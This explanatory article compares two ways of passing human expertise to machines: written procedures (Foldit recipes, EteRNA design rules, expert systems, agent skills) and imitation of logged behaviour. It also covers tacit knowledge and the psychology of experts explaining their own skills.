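# Learning from human experts: written procedures compared with imitation of logged behaviour

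## What are the two ways of learning from an expert?

Learning from human experts is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with transferring human skills to machines, and there are two main ways to do it. Experts can write down how they do the job, in words or code, for the machine to follow. Alternatively, engineers can collect records of experts at work and train a program to imitate the experts or to pursue the goals they seem to have had.

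The team behind Foldit had to choose between these two methods. Foldit is an online game in which players bend and pack models of proteins, looking for the shape with the lowest energy. Some players had become very good at it, and the team could have applied machine learning to detailed logs of their games. Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, explain that they decided against this because the players understand their own strategies better than anyone, so it made more sense to let them write those strategies down than to have a program learn approximations. In 2009 the team added tools to the game that let players write their methods as small programs and share them.

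The argument is reasonable, but it conflates understanding what one does with being able to write it down. A player might see exactly why a fold works and still be unable to turn that into instructions. Foldit players also had help that most experts lack, because the game's moves already had names and buttons, so a player could write a method as a series of moves. Khatib and colleagues report no model trained on the same logs, so their paper gives a reason for the choice but does not test it.

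### One skill, and the words for it

Sorting support tickets is a more everyday skill. Suppose a software company gets a few hundred messages a day from customers with problems. An experienced employee named Dana reads each one and decides who should deal with it and how soon.

The *situation* is everything that bears on Dana's decision: the text of the ticket, who the customer is, whether six similar tickets arrived in the last hour. The *action* is what she does, such as sending the ticket to the accounts team and marking it urgent. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Researchers usually write a policy π as a = π(s), where s is the situation and a is the action. If the same situation can lead to different actions, they write π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. Dana has a policy even if she has never thought about it. A page of instructions can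 also be a policy, and so can a neural network.

A *demonstration* is one recorded performance of the task. It consists of the sequence (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, from when Dana opens the ticket to when she passes it on. A *behaviour log* is a stored collection of demonstrations. Help-desk software produces one automatically because it keeps a history of every ticket. The log doesn't include all the information Dana used. If she glanced at a status page on her other screen before marking the ticket urgent, the log shows that she marked it urgent but not that she looked at the page.

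A *codified procedure* is an explicit statement of how to do the task, in words or code, that a person can read and another person or machine can follow. An example is "If more than one person at the same customer cannot log in, send the ticket to accounts and mark it urgent." *Codification* is the work of turning Dana's skill into a set of such statements. It is hard because of her *tacit knowledge*, meaning whatever she can use but has not stated or cannot state. She may never have mentioned that one large customer calls everything an emergency, but she would say so in an interview. She may also sense from a polite ticket that the customer is about to leave but be unable to explain how she knows, and an interview may not help with that.

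A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, while a *reward function* is a rule that scores situations, actions or results by how good they are. For the ticket desk, a reward function might add a point for each ticket that reaches the right team at the first try and subtract one for every hour an urgent ticket waits. If the company merged the accounts team into billing, Dana's old routing rule would send tickets to a queue that no longer exists, but the scoring rule would not need to change.

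In an *audit*, someone other than the system's maker examines the system to establish what it will do and why. An auditor at this company might want to know whether the system puts tickets in broken English at the back of the queue and, if so, what in the system causes this.

### Four methods

Methods of learning from Dana differ in whether they capture how she acts or how to judge the result, and in whether people state that knowledge outright or a program infers it from records.

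| | Stated by people | Inferred from records |
|---|---|---|
| **How to act** | Written procedures: Dana writes out her routing rules | Behavioural cloning: a model learns to predict where Dana would send a ticket |
| **How to judge the result** | Rubrics: Dana lists what makes a ticket well handled | Inverse reinforcement learning: a program works out what Dana seems to be aiming at |

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest form of *imitation learning*, which covers any method that learns a policy from demonstrations. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) describe recording a skilled operator and then running a learning program over the record. They also remark that the method tries to avoid questioning experts about their behaviour, which is a good part of its appeal. Nobody has to interview Dana, and the model may even learn her sense of which customers are about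 to leave, provided that the log contains whatever she is responding to.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same log and looks for a reward function that would make the logged behaviour good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Optimality is a strong assumption. If Dana puts every ticket in the general queue on Friday afternoons because she is tired, a program that treats her behaviour as optimal will look for a reward function that makes the general queue the best place for those tickets.

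A *rubric* is a written list of criteria by which experts, or a model standing in for them, grade a result. Neither a rubric nor an inferred reward function specifies what a machine should do with the next ticket. Somebody still has to find a policy that scores well, typically through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn higher scores. This extra step often takes a lot of resources, but the machine is not tied to Dana's way of working and could in principle find a better one.

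Some products fit more than one cell of the table. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork learns new skills through screen recordings and voice-over explanations* describes a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude Cowork for users who would rather show a task than write instructions for it. They record their screen while doing the task and explain aloud what they are doing, and the assistant converts the recording into a reusable procedure. The assistant can therefore work from both a demonstration and a spoken statement of the method.

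### From expert systems to language models

The first sustained use of written procedures was in *expert systems*, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from if-then rules taken from specialists. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) gives the example of PUFF, a program from his Stanford group and a San Francisco hospital that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. All its diagnostic knowledge was in 55 rules, which engineers had drawn from one lung specialist using a hundred carefully chosen cases. No textbook contained these rules. On 150 further cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be. The engineers were aiming for agreement with experts, which does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and they achieved it with less than 50 hours of the specialist's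 time.

Feigenbaum thought that experts could not simply dictate such rules. He argued that much of their knowledge stays private because they are unable to say how they perform, even when they are willing to. He thought a second person could uncover this knowledge by working painstakingly through a large number of specific cases.

That work was slow. In *Knowledge Engineering*, the Stanford researchers who built DENDRAL, a chemistry program begun in 1965, and MYCIN, which gave advice on infectious diseases, describe it as a bottleneck. For MYCIN, the expert told an engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer made the change, reran old cases, and discussed anything that had broken with the expert. The expert then tried new cases until something else went wrong, and they repeated the process. The researchers had also hoped that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others,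 but they had to back away from this. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to put a number on how certain the new one was.

Around 1990, other researchers were trying to skip the interview. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a modified Chevy van using input from a video camera and a laser rangefinder. The training required less than five minutes of human driving. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, applied this approach to piloting. Bain and Sammut recount that three people flew the same plan 30 times each in a flight simulator, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A learning program turned these into decision trees, which are branching series of tests on things like airspeed and the angle of the nose. The trees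 could take off, fly the course and land.

The log in that project contained the pilots' actions but not what they were reacting to. The researchers had no way of finding out, so they assumed a delay and paired each action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier. They also divided the flight into seven stages and wrote by hand the code that decided when to move from one stage to the next, so even this early clone was partly a written procedure.

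Researchers also cloned other skills, including pole balancing and crane operation (Bratko 1997). Besides a working controller, Bratko wanted to understand what an exceptional operator is doing and why, so that less gifted operators could benefit. Early clones were poorly suited to this. Bain and Sammut complain that the learned rule sets were very often large and hard to understand, and that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data.

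Language models have brought written procedures back because they can take instructions in ordinary prose, so nobody needs to translate Dana's advice into formal rules with certainty numbers. People now share such instructions in a standard format called Agent Skills, which Anthropic originally developed for *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Jones reports in *Agent Skills* that more than 70 agent platforms support the format and that people have published over a million skills. These figures measure supply and are weak evidence of quality. The old bottleneck also remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes procedures written by experts as precise but slow to produce and maintain.

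Companies still collect behaviour logs, sometimes on a far larger scale than in early cloning work. Meta installed software on its US employees' computers that records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications to train agents to do office tasks, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, which relies on a Reuters report. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, reported that in June 2026 Meta was looking into security concerns about the technology and that the programme was due to pause for an unknown period. The episode points to a practical difference between the methods, which is that a log can capture anything that happens during recording, including things nobody would have chosen to put in a written procedure.

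### Why the choice matters for oversight

People can read a written procedure before anyone uses it. Suppose the ticket instructions include the line "customers on the free plan go to the back of the queue, whatever the problem". A manager or an auditor can find that line, object to it and remove it before it affects any tickets. If a cloned model has learned the same habit from Dana, the auditor has to look for it mainly by testing the model's behaviour, giving it tickets from free and paying customers and comparing the results. An auditor who doesn't think of that comparison could miss the habit.

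The builders of DENDRAL and MYCIN wanted readable systems for a more practical reason. In *Knowledge Engineering* they explain that people can improve such a system by criticizing it, even if they don't know how the program works. For example, a doctor who can follow the system's reasoning can point out the wrong step.

However, reading a policy's rules doesn't always reveal how it will behave. PUFF's specialist had supplied the knowledge behind all 55 rules, but Feigenbaum reports that the expert was still sometimes surprised by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. A person can agree with every rule and not foresee what the rules do together, which is why the engineers kept running cases. A written policy can also be hard to understand if there is too much of it. The cloned autopilots ended up as if-statements in the programming language C, which anyone with some training can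 read line by line, but their makers still found many of the rule sets hard to understand.

PUFF's software applied its rules mechanically, but a language model that works from Dana's instructions is itself a learned policy and may misread or skip a line. Zhou and colleagues call a skill a "partially inspectable" object, which seems right, because an auditor can read all the instructions but must still check what the agent does with them.

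## How does a crowd turn a skill into written procedures?

The Foldit team let its players write the procedures, and about a year later thousands of small programs were in circulation. For a crowd to manage this, people need a language to write in. They then share what they write, edit each other's versions, test the results, keep what works, and combine the best pieces. EteRNA, an online game about designing RNA molecules, followed similar steps but used a statistical method to select what to keep. A study of professional programmers is a useful comparison because it included writing and testing but had no good way to select.

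### A language to write in

Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2011) recount in *Analysis of Social Gameplay Macros in the Foldit Cookbook* that Foldit players started a wiki soon after the game's release, used part of it for strategies, and began asking for tools to carry those strategies out. In June 2009 the team gave them the "cookbook", which let a player write a "recipe" by picking moves from a menu and putting them in order. Players already made these moves by hand. "Shake" repacks the side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from a protein's backbone. "Wiggle" adjusts the backbone and side chains together to lower the energy. "Rubber bands" pull chosen parts of the protein towards each other.

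People who had never programmed could write recipes this way, but the language had no loops and no "if", and recipes could not access some of the game's settings. In October 2009 the team also let players write recipes in the scripting language Lua, which removed these limits. Scripts took many weeks to overtake the block recipes in popularity, and players kept writing both kinds.

The limits of the block language shaped the recipes players wrote. A player called Grom had noticed that a protein often reached a better energy if he pushed it out of shape and then shook and wiggled it. In the block language, the easiest way to push was with rubber bands. His recipe Quake, from August 2009, attaches bands at regular intervals along the chain, squeezes the protein, removes the bands, shakes and wiggles, then repeats this with the bands in other places. At times Quake made up over 40 percent of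 all recipe runs in the game. Scripts later let players change how strongly atoms repel each other, so they could squeeze and release a protein without bands, as the game's most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, does.

### How recipes spread

From May to August 2010, Foldit players took part in CASP9, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins. Khatib and colleagues counted 721 players who ran 5,488 different recipes a total of 158,682 times over three and a half months. In the same period, 568 players wrote 5,202 recipes. The recipes fell into four kinds.

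| Kind of recipe | What it does | When players tend to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb and minimise | Disturbs the protein, then lowers its energy again, to get out of a dead end | Depends on the recipe |
| Aggressive rebuilding | Rebuilds a whole region to look for different shapes, often over a long run | Mostly the middle of a puzzle |
| Local optimise | Works along the backbone, improving one segment at a time | Mostly the end |
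| Set constraints | Adds rubber bands or relabels parts of the structure, to steer later moves | Mostly the opening |

Most recipes were rarely used. Cooper and colleagues found that only 1,139 of the 5,488 ran ten times or more, and only 26 ran a thousand times or more. One recipe, Blue Fuse, ran 24,273 times, about 15 percent of all runs.

Once a player shared a recipe publicly, anyone could open it, change it and save the result as a "child", and the Foldit website listed each recipe's parent and children. Steven Pletsch wrote a recipe called Acid Tweeker v0.5 in December 2009. A player called vertex used it as the template for Blue Fuse, and other players then made their own versions of Blue Fuse. Loop Rebuild's author, by contrast, reworked his recipe many times and shared two intermediate versions with his group before releasing version 2.0 to everyone. Only 16 recipes had more than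 ten descendants, though the listings leave out any recipe that a player retyped from scratch after reading someone else's.

Sharing let players who wrote no recipes use the skill of those who did. A group of 246 players used only other people's recipes, running them over 36,000 times, although 13 of them account for more than half of those runs. Other players built up private collections. Vertex shared some of his work and kept some private. He told the University of Washington that he had shared Blue Fuse fully because Foldit was more than a game, and that players "collaborate and compete at the same time". But Khatib and colleagues' usage table also lists his recipe "0 bounce 00.080", which he kept private and ran 1,281 times.

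### How Blue Fuse works

Atoms that come too close together repel each other, which raises the protein's energy. In a tightly packed protein almost any movement causes a collision, so a program that only accepts improvements soon gets stuck in a *local minimum*. A local minimum is a shape that every small change makes worse, even though larger changes may lead to much better shapes.

Blue Fuse gets around this by making collisions cheap for a while:

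1. It lowers the repulsion to 5 percent of its normal strength and shakes, so that side chains can settle into positions that would otherwise clash. Then it restores the full repulsion and wiggles, which pushes overlapping atoms apart.
2. It does the same again with the repulsion at 7 percent.
3. It lowers the repulsion to 30 percent and wiggles, then restores it and wiggles once more.

The procedure contracts and expands the protein several times and keeps the lowest-energy shape it has found. The protein can end up in a shape that small improvements alone would not have reached.

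In the same period, scientists in David Baker's laboratory, who work on the Rosetta software that Foldit uses, were developing a method called Fast Relax, which they had not yet published. Each round starts with the repulsion at 2 percent and raises it to 25, 55 and then 100 percent, repacking the side chains and minimising the energy at each stage. Fast Relax typically runs for 5 to 15 rounds.

Khatib and colleagues call the similarity striking, though it is a little less so given that the players and the scientists used the same energy function and the game's designers had chosen to include the repulsion setting in the scripting language. Softening the repulsion was also an old idea in protein folding, to which both groups added repeated cycles of weakening and restoring it.

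### How good was it?

The researchers compared Blue Fuse, Fast Relax and Classic Relax, the published method that Rosetta had used since 2002, on 6,758 structures of 62 proteins. Some structures were correct or nearly correct, and others were wrong models generated by Rosetta. In a given amount of computing time, Blue Fuse reached a lower average energy than Classic Relax, and Fast Relax reached a lower average energy than both.

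That comparison puts Blue Fuse at a disadvantage, because Foldit's shake and wiggle are simplified versions of Rosetta's tools that run fast enough for a game. So the researchers also rewrote Fast Relax as a Foldit script. With the same tools, Blue Fuse reached lower energies in runs of under 200 seconds, but Fast Relax still did better in longer runs. Players ran Blue Fuse for 122 seconds on average. It probably does well in short runs because people sitting at a screen favour recipes that show results while they wait.

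Running Blue Fuse again and again eventually stops helping. Players found they could get further by combining it with other recipes. One combination, A Deep Breath, chains Blue Fuse with two recipes called Breathe and Breathe Too. It takes longer than Blue Fuse but reaches lower energies than any of the three alone.

All of these results are about energy. A low energy is a sign that a predicted shape is right, but the benchmark did not check the shapes themselves. A more serious limit is that the researchers found no recipe that produced top models without a person deciding when to use it. A local-optimise recipe is useless on a protein that is still stretched out in a line, because any successful prediction will have to bend that line and the optimising will need to be redone. Many rebuilding recipes need a player to choose which region to rebuild.

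The best players also used the same recipes at different times from other players. Most people used one called tlaloc Contract 3.00 about equally at every stage of a puzzle, while top players saved it for the end. So the crowd had written down many good moves, but not how to judge when to make them. Zoran Popović, who led the project, told the University of Washington that "the art of discovery still rests with creative game play". Timing also makes recipes hard to grade, since a recipe's value depends on the state of the protein when a player launches it.

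### Forty rules about RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called nucleotides: A, C, G and U. The chain folds because G pairs with C and, more weakly, A pairs with U. In EteRNA, the player gets a target shape and has to find a nucleotide sequence that folds into it. The game estimates the folding energy immediately, but a later study from the project, *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches*, acknowledges that these estimates are imperfect. A design that looks perfect on screen can fold into the wrong shape in a test tube, so somebody has to make the molecule and measure it.

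*RNA design rules from a massive open laboratory* (Lee et al., 2014) describes how players received weekly laboratory results, compared designs that had folded properly with designs that had not, and proposed 40 rules to explain the difference. *Energy forces at work in multi loops*, a guide by the player Eli Fisker, shows what such a rule looks like. It deals with multiloops, junctions where several paired stretches of RNA meet. Fisker shows that turning a GC pair around changes the energy of the junction, and tells readers to put the red nucleotide (G, in the game's colours) on the right. People can follow this rule without sharing Fisker's feel for RNA, and a computer can check any design against it.

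Some of the 40 rules will overlap, and others may be superstitions based on a few lucky designs. To find out which ones matter, Lee and colleagues used *sparse regression*, a statistical method that predicts a result from as few factors as possible.

The starting point is a weighted sum. If r₁ to r₄₀ record how well a design follows each rule, then

predicted laboratory score = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₄₀r₄₀

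where b is a baseline and each weight w says how much a rule counts. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. It will generally give every rule some weight, including rules that only fit the noise. In its most common form, sparse regression minimises

average squared error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀|)

so each rule has to pay for its weight at a price λ.

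Here is an invented example with three rules and four designs. A design gets +1 for each rule it follows and −1 for each rule it breaks.

| Design | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Laboratory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 88 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 82 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 56 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 54 |

Ordinary regression gives a baseline of 70 and weights of 15, 2 and 1. It fits all four scores perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the weights are right, because four adjustable numbers can fit almost any four scores.

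With λ set to 6, dropping rule B would add 4 to the average squared error, while keeping its weight at 2 would add a penalty of 6 × 2 = 12. Any smaller weight would also give a higher total of error and penalty than dropping the rule, so rule B goes. Rule C goes too, because dropping it adds only 1 to the error. Dropping rule A would add 225, so it stays, but its weight shrinks from 15 to 12 to reduce the penalty. The prediction is now 82 for designs that follow rule A and 58 for designs that break it. This fits the four designs slightly worse but is more likely to be right about a fifth. Researchers normally choose λ by checking which value predicts best on held-back designs.

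On the real data, the method kept five of the 40 rules. The other 35 may still be true. If two rules are nearly the same, the regression can give one of them the weight for both. And if every player already follows a rule, the regression cannot give it any weight, however important it is, because no designs break it.

The five rules became a program called EteRNABot. The rules give the program a formula for grading designs, but it still has to search for a sequence that gets a high grade. In the previous section's terms, the players supplied something closer to a rubric than a policy.

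Lee and colleagues then tested EteRNABot on new target shapes against the players and two established design programs, NUPACK and RNAInverse. It beat both programs but not the players. Carnegie Mellon University (2014), which ran the project with Stanford, described it as faster than humans but unable to match the quality of their designs. Five rules and a search therefore reproduced much of the skill. The rest may depend on the discarded rules, on combinations of rules that a weighted sum cannot express, or on things that no player wrote down. The test does not distinguish between these explanations. In *EternaBrain*, Koodli, Keep and colleagues (2019) later tried training a neural network on players' recorded moves instead.

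The players also went on to publish their own findings. Stanford Medicine's *journal to publish paper by video gamers* (2016) reports on a paper that players researched without expert scientists guiding or collating the work. One finding was that symmetrical puzzle shapes that look pleasing tend to be difficult to design.

### What did the selecting?

Foldit's five-star rating system for recipes was nearly useless. Cooper and colleagues found that a recipe received on average one vote for every four people who used it, even though a pop-up in the game asked for one. Most votes were five stars. The researchers suggest that players stop using recipes they dislike without rating them, or avoid giving low ratings for fear that the author will stop sharing.

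Good recipes spread anyway, and players said in interviews that this happened mainly by word of mouth. They used the author's name to decide which of several thousand recipes to try, checked the results against the game's score, and recommended the recipes that worked. A player could run Blue Fuse for two minutes and see whether the energy had gone down. Because trials were so quick, hundreds of people could test the same recipe on different proteins, and a recipe that worked only for its author would not have lasted.

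Each trial in EteRNA took much more time and material, because it required real molecules and a wait for the laboratory, so testing all 40 rules separately would have been slow. Regression avoided this, because every measured design provides some evidence about every rule that it follows or breaks. Later rounds had many more measurements. *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* reports collecting tens of thousands of designs and testing them on repurposed sequencing chips. Players could use any tools they liked, including design algorithms. They are still designing RNA sensors with laboratory feedback in *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs*, from November 2025.

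An objective score can only select for what it measures. Foldit players found recipes that lower the computed energy quickly, but if the energy function is wrong about a protein, a recipe such as Blue Fuse will quickly find a wrong shape. EteRNA's laboratory scores are better in this respect because they come from measuring the actual molecule.

### Programmers without a score

Many skills have no energy function or laboratory score. Arab, LaToza and colleagues (2022) studied one such skill in *An Exploratory Study of Sharing Strategic Programming Knowledge*. They asked 19 experienced developers (median nine years' experience) to write down how they approach a common problem in web development, and 15 mostly less experienced developers (median three years) to try out what the first group wrote.

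Each author took one of three tasks: finding out why a web page is slow, finding errors that a page fails to handle, or finding out why an element on a page looks wrong. *An Exploratory Study of Writing and Revising Explicit Programming Strategies* (Arab, LaToza and Ko, 2020), an earlier report on the same study, gives the full instructions. For the slow page, authors saw a naive five-step strategy with an explanation of its weaknesses, and had to write a better one with enough detail for someone who knew web development but not this particular task. The researchers also offered a notation called Roboto, mostly ordinary English with loops and conditions added, but authors didn't have to use it.

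Of the 28 people who received a task, 19 wrote a strategy. The strategies ranged from 4 to 78 lines, with a median of 34. The other nine accepted a task but later withdrew, for reasons that included lack of time, doubts about their expertise and not having a procedural strategy. The researchers conclude that experienced developers can write down their strategies. This is clearly true of the 19, but it would be fairer to say that 19 of the 28 could.

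Fourteen of the 19 people who wrote strategies agreed that writing them took a lot of concentration, effort and energy. Nine agreed that it was hard to put their thoughts into words, and eight disagreed. The most common difficulty was deciding how general to be, because a strategy that covers every case becomes too vague to help, and a detailed one fits only a few situations. One author said that keeping the description easy to follow would probably mean leaving out many edge cases and essential information. Others struggled to recall steps that had become habits, or to guess how much a reader would know.

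The users then worked through the strategies on prepared web applications and sent in 150 comments. They complained most often about missing steps, and next most often about steps whose purpose they could not understand. One user got stuck because a strategy called on a sub-strategy that its author had never written. A mistake like that in a Foldit script would stop the program the first time anyone ran it, but here it went unnoticed until a person reached that line.

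Some of the comments sent back to the authors were very useful. One author had told readers to look at the "NET section" of a browser tool, a user could not find it, and the author agreed that this needed fixing. Other comments led to disputes. In a strategy for handling errors, an author identified as A7 advised using stored procedures (queries saved inside a database) to limit SQL injection, an attack in which someone inserts commands into a database through an input field. A user correctly replied that stored procedures do not prevent this by default and named two techniques that do. The same user asked what several vague steps meant and what exactly a reader should "check". A7 concluded that the user was not a web developer, and said that what to do next was up to the developer because each situation is different.

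A7 may have been right about some of the vaguer complaints, but the study provides no way to tell. A written strategy depends on a human reader, so when it fails, the author and the reader can each blame the other. The author of a Foldit recipe that fails to lower the energy cannot blame the person who ran it. Judging by what happened to Foldit's star ratings, collecting more opinions might not help much. Community-written skill files for language-model agents can have the same problem if nobody tests them on tasks with a checkable result.

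The developers also had fewer chances to improve their strategies than the Foldit players. Only two users tried each strategy, and the task page told them only that "an expert developer" had written it, so they could not judge it by the developer's reputation. The developers said how they might respond to the feedback, but nobody tested a revised version, and users could not build on each other's changes.

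Written strategies can still help programmers. Arab and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which developers worked more systematically and successfully when they received explicit strategies. However, the researchers in those experiments already knew that the strategies were effective.

It should be possible to score strategies for some programming tasks. The practice page for the visual-style task contained deliberate defects, including the wrong header colour, border colour and button background. A researcher could count how many of these a person finds with each strategy and measure how long it takes. The study instead analysed the users' comments, which suits its question about what people find difficult. Ranking the strategies would have required far more than two users for each one, because some users may be better programmers than others.

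## What is lost when a skill is written down?

The people who tried the programmers' strategies complained most often about missing steps, and Foldit's players wrote thousands of recipes without writing down how to judge when to use them. Gaps like these have several causes. Perhaps nobody asked the expert for the missing piece, or the expert does it so automatically that it no longer seems worth mentioning. Some skills involve seeing or feeling something that is hard to describe. Others depend on belonging to a group and keeping up with how its members do things. A better interview can close some of these gaps but not others, depending on the cause.

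### Four kinds of loss

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. He also considered the objection that police had begun to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which they could combine into a reasonable likeness. People can therefore tell much more when they are given a way to express it, much as Foldit's menu of moves helped its players. Polanyi replied that the witness still has to match a remembered nose to a picture of one, and cannot say how they do that either.

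The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, don't realise that others need it, or don't know they are using it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body and the senses, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Physicists can describe balancing, and engineers can build a machine that does it, but a written description doesn't help a beginner stay upright. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. For example, riding a bicycle in traffic takes a sense of when drivers will give way, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins thinks people can acquire this kind only by taking part in the community.

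Splitting the relational kind in two is useful because an expert who was never asked needs different help from one who has stopped noticing. The four kinds might look like this at Dana's ticket desk.

| Why it goes missing | Example | What might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | One large customer calls everything an emergency | Asking Dana about particular tickets |
| She no longer notices it | She glances at the status page before marking a ticket urgent | Watching her work, or having a newcomer follow her instructions |
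| It lies in perception or the body | She senses from a polite ticket that a customer is about to leave | Asking her to point to what she is reacting to, or practice with feedback |
| It depends on the community | She knows what her colleagues currently mean by "urgent" | Working there, and revising the instructions often |

Experts can't always tell how much of their skill can be written down. Dana might say she could never explain the polite tickets. People have said similar things about running a simulated factory and about telling male chicks from female ones, yet a few lines of writing can cover much of either skill.

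### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle gave a more general reason to expect some loss. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult a rule well or badly, because they have to pick one that fits the case and work out what it requires. If doing this well meant consulting a second rule, then using the second rule well would require a third, and nobody would ever act. So at some point a person must apply a rule well without another rule for how to do it.

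Suppose Dana's instructions are to mark a ticket urgent if more than one person at the same customer cannot log in. A ticket arrives that reads "since lunch the page just spins for some of us". The instructions don't make clear whether that counts as being unable to log in. Dana could add a line about spinning pages, but someone would still have to decide whether it covers the next odd complaint.

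The argument shows that something is always left over. It doesn't show how much, or that any particular piece of knowledge can't be written down. The line about spinning pages might well prevent a dozen mistakes. In an ordinary computer program, the regress stops harmlessly because the processor carries out each instruction without interpreting it. But a programmer must first turn "cannot log in" into conditions the machine can check. When a language model follows Dana's instructions, the regress stops at the model's trained ability to read them, which nobody wrote down.

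### A factory that people could run but not explain

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people did a task with what they could report about it. One of their tasks was a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the player chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory made, and tried to keep the output at a target level. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind it:

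new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both on a scale from 1 to 12. On about two thirds of turns, the program also moves the output up or down by one. The target output is 9, and anything from 8 to 10 counts as a hit.

The factory is confusing because its output depends on the previous output as well as on the workforce. Suppose it has just made 6,000 tons and the player employs 900 workers. Ignoring the random part, the next output is 18 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the player keeps 900 workers, the output after that is 18 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and it continues to alternate between the two.

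Players got better at controlling the factory with practice. But when the researchers asked them to write down how they had done it, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words", according to *Implicit learning*, a review by Dienes and Berry (1997). Others wrote something general about raising and lowering the workforce. Practice also didn't improve their predictions of the next output on a questionnaire. Detailed verbal instruction about how the system worked improved people's questionnaire answers but not their control of the factory.

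The skill is easy to write down for anyone who knows the equation. The player should add the last output to the target and halve the result. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the target is 9,000, then (5 + 9) / 2 = 7, so 700 workers will bring the factory to its target. When the result isn't a whole number, rounding either way still keeps output in the target range, apart from the random part. The players were probably silent because they didn't have the skill in the form of a rule, not because it couldn't be put into words.

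Later experiments suggest that they instead remembered what had worked in particular situations, much like looking up an answer in a table. Dienes and Berry describe a study by Marescaux and co-workers in which people answered questions about specific moments, such as what to do next if they had just employed 400 workers and made 8,000 tons. People did better when the moment came from their own earlier play and the target was the one they had practised with. They did poorly on made-up situations. If people learn this way, an interviewer who asks for the general rule is asking for something they never had, and showing them cases is a better approach. Feigenbaum's group had worked through cases in this way with the lung specialist behind PUFF.

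Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the factory better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two competing ways of learning. Buchner and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation. A good player stays near the target and so sees only a small part of what the factory can do, while a bad player gets into many different situations and can answer questions about more of them.

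In one experiment, 38 students each played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who had seen more different situations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). In a second experiment, however, players whose target kept changing saw more situations than players with a fixed target (about 40 compared with 31) but answered fewer questions correctly (about 8 out of 24 compared with 10). The range of a person's experience therefore explains some of what they can report, but clearly not all of it.

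### Testing instructions on someone else

A good way to test an expert's account is to give it to someone who has never done the task, because an account can be long and confident and still be useless. Dienes and Berry report that Stanley and colleagues did this with the sugar factory task and a similar one. After every block of ten turns, the learners wrote complete instructions, which other people tried to follow. The instructions helped only if the learner had written them about four blocks after their own play improved. Many learners did come to explain the task usefully, but only some time after they could do it.

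In another experiment in the review, people studied strings of letters put together by hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Afterwards they described their rules and strategies as fully as they could, and the researchers applied these descriptions mechanically to the same strings. The descriptions gave the right answer 53 percent of the time, so they kept only about a quarter of the advantage over guessing.

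More specific questions can recover much of the rest. In a similar task, Dulany and co-workers asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and these marks almost completely accounted for their judgements. Results like this led Shanks and St. John to conclude in 1994 that nobody had convincingly shown learning to be unconscious. Dienes and Berry partly disagree, pointing out that people judged the strings better than chance even when they believed they were guessing. An expert who believes they are guessing might be able to answer the right question but would have no reason to mention what they know unprompted.

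### Reasons that are wrong

Besides leaving things out, experts can say things that aren't true. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe laying out four pairs of nylon stockings and asking 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of people chose them, so position had a large effect. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

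An interviewer who wrote up these people's reasons would have a list of criteria for judging stockings that had nothing to do with how they chose. Similarly, Dana might say that she sends a ticket to the top of the queue because the problem sounds serious, when she is responding to how well the customer writes.

The stockings experiment is an extreme case, though. There was no real difference between the pairs, so no reason based on quality could be correct, and the participants had no expertise in stockings. Experts who get regular feedback have more chances to find out that a reason is wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a sincere explanation needs checking against what the person does.

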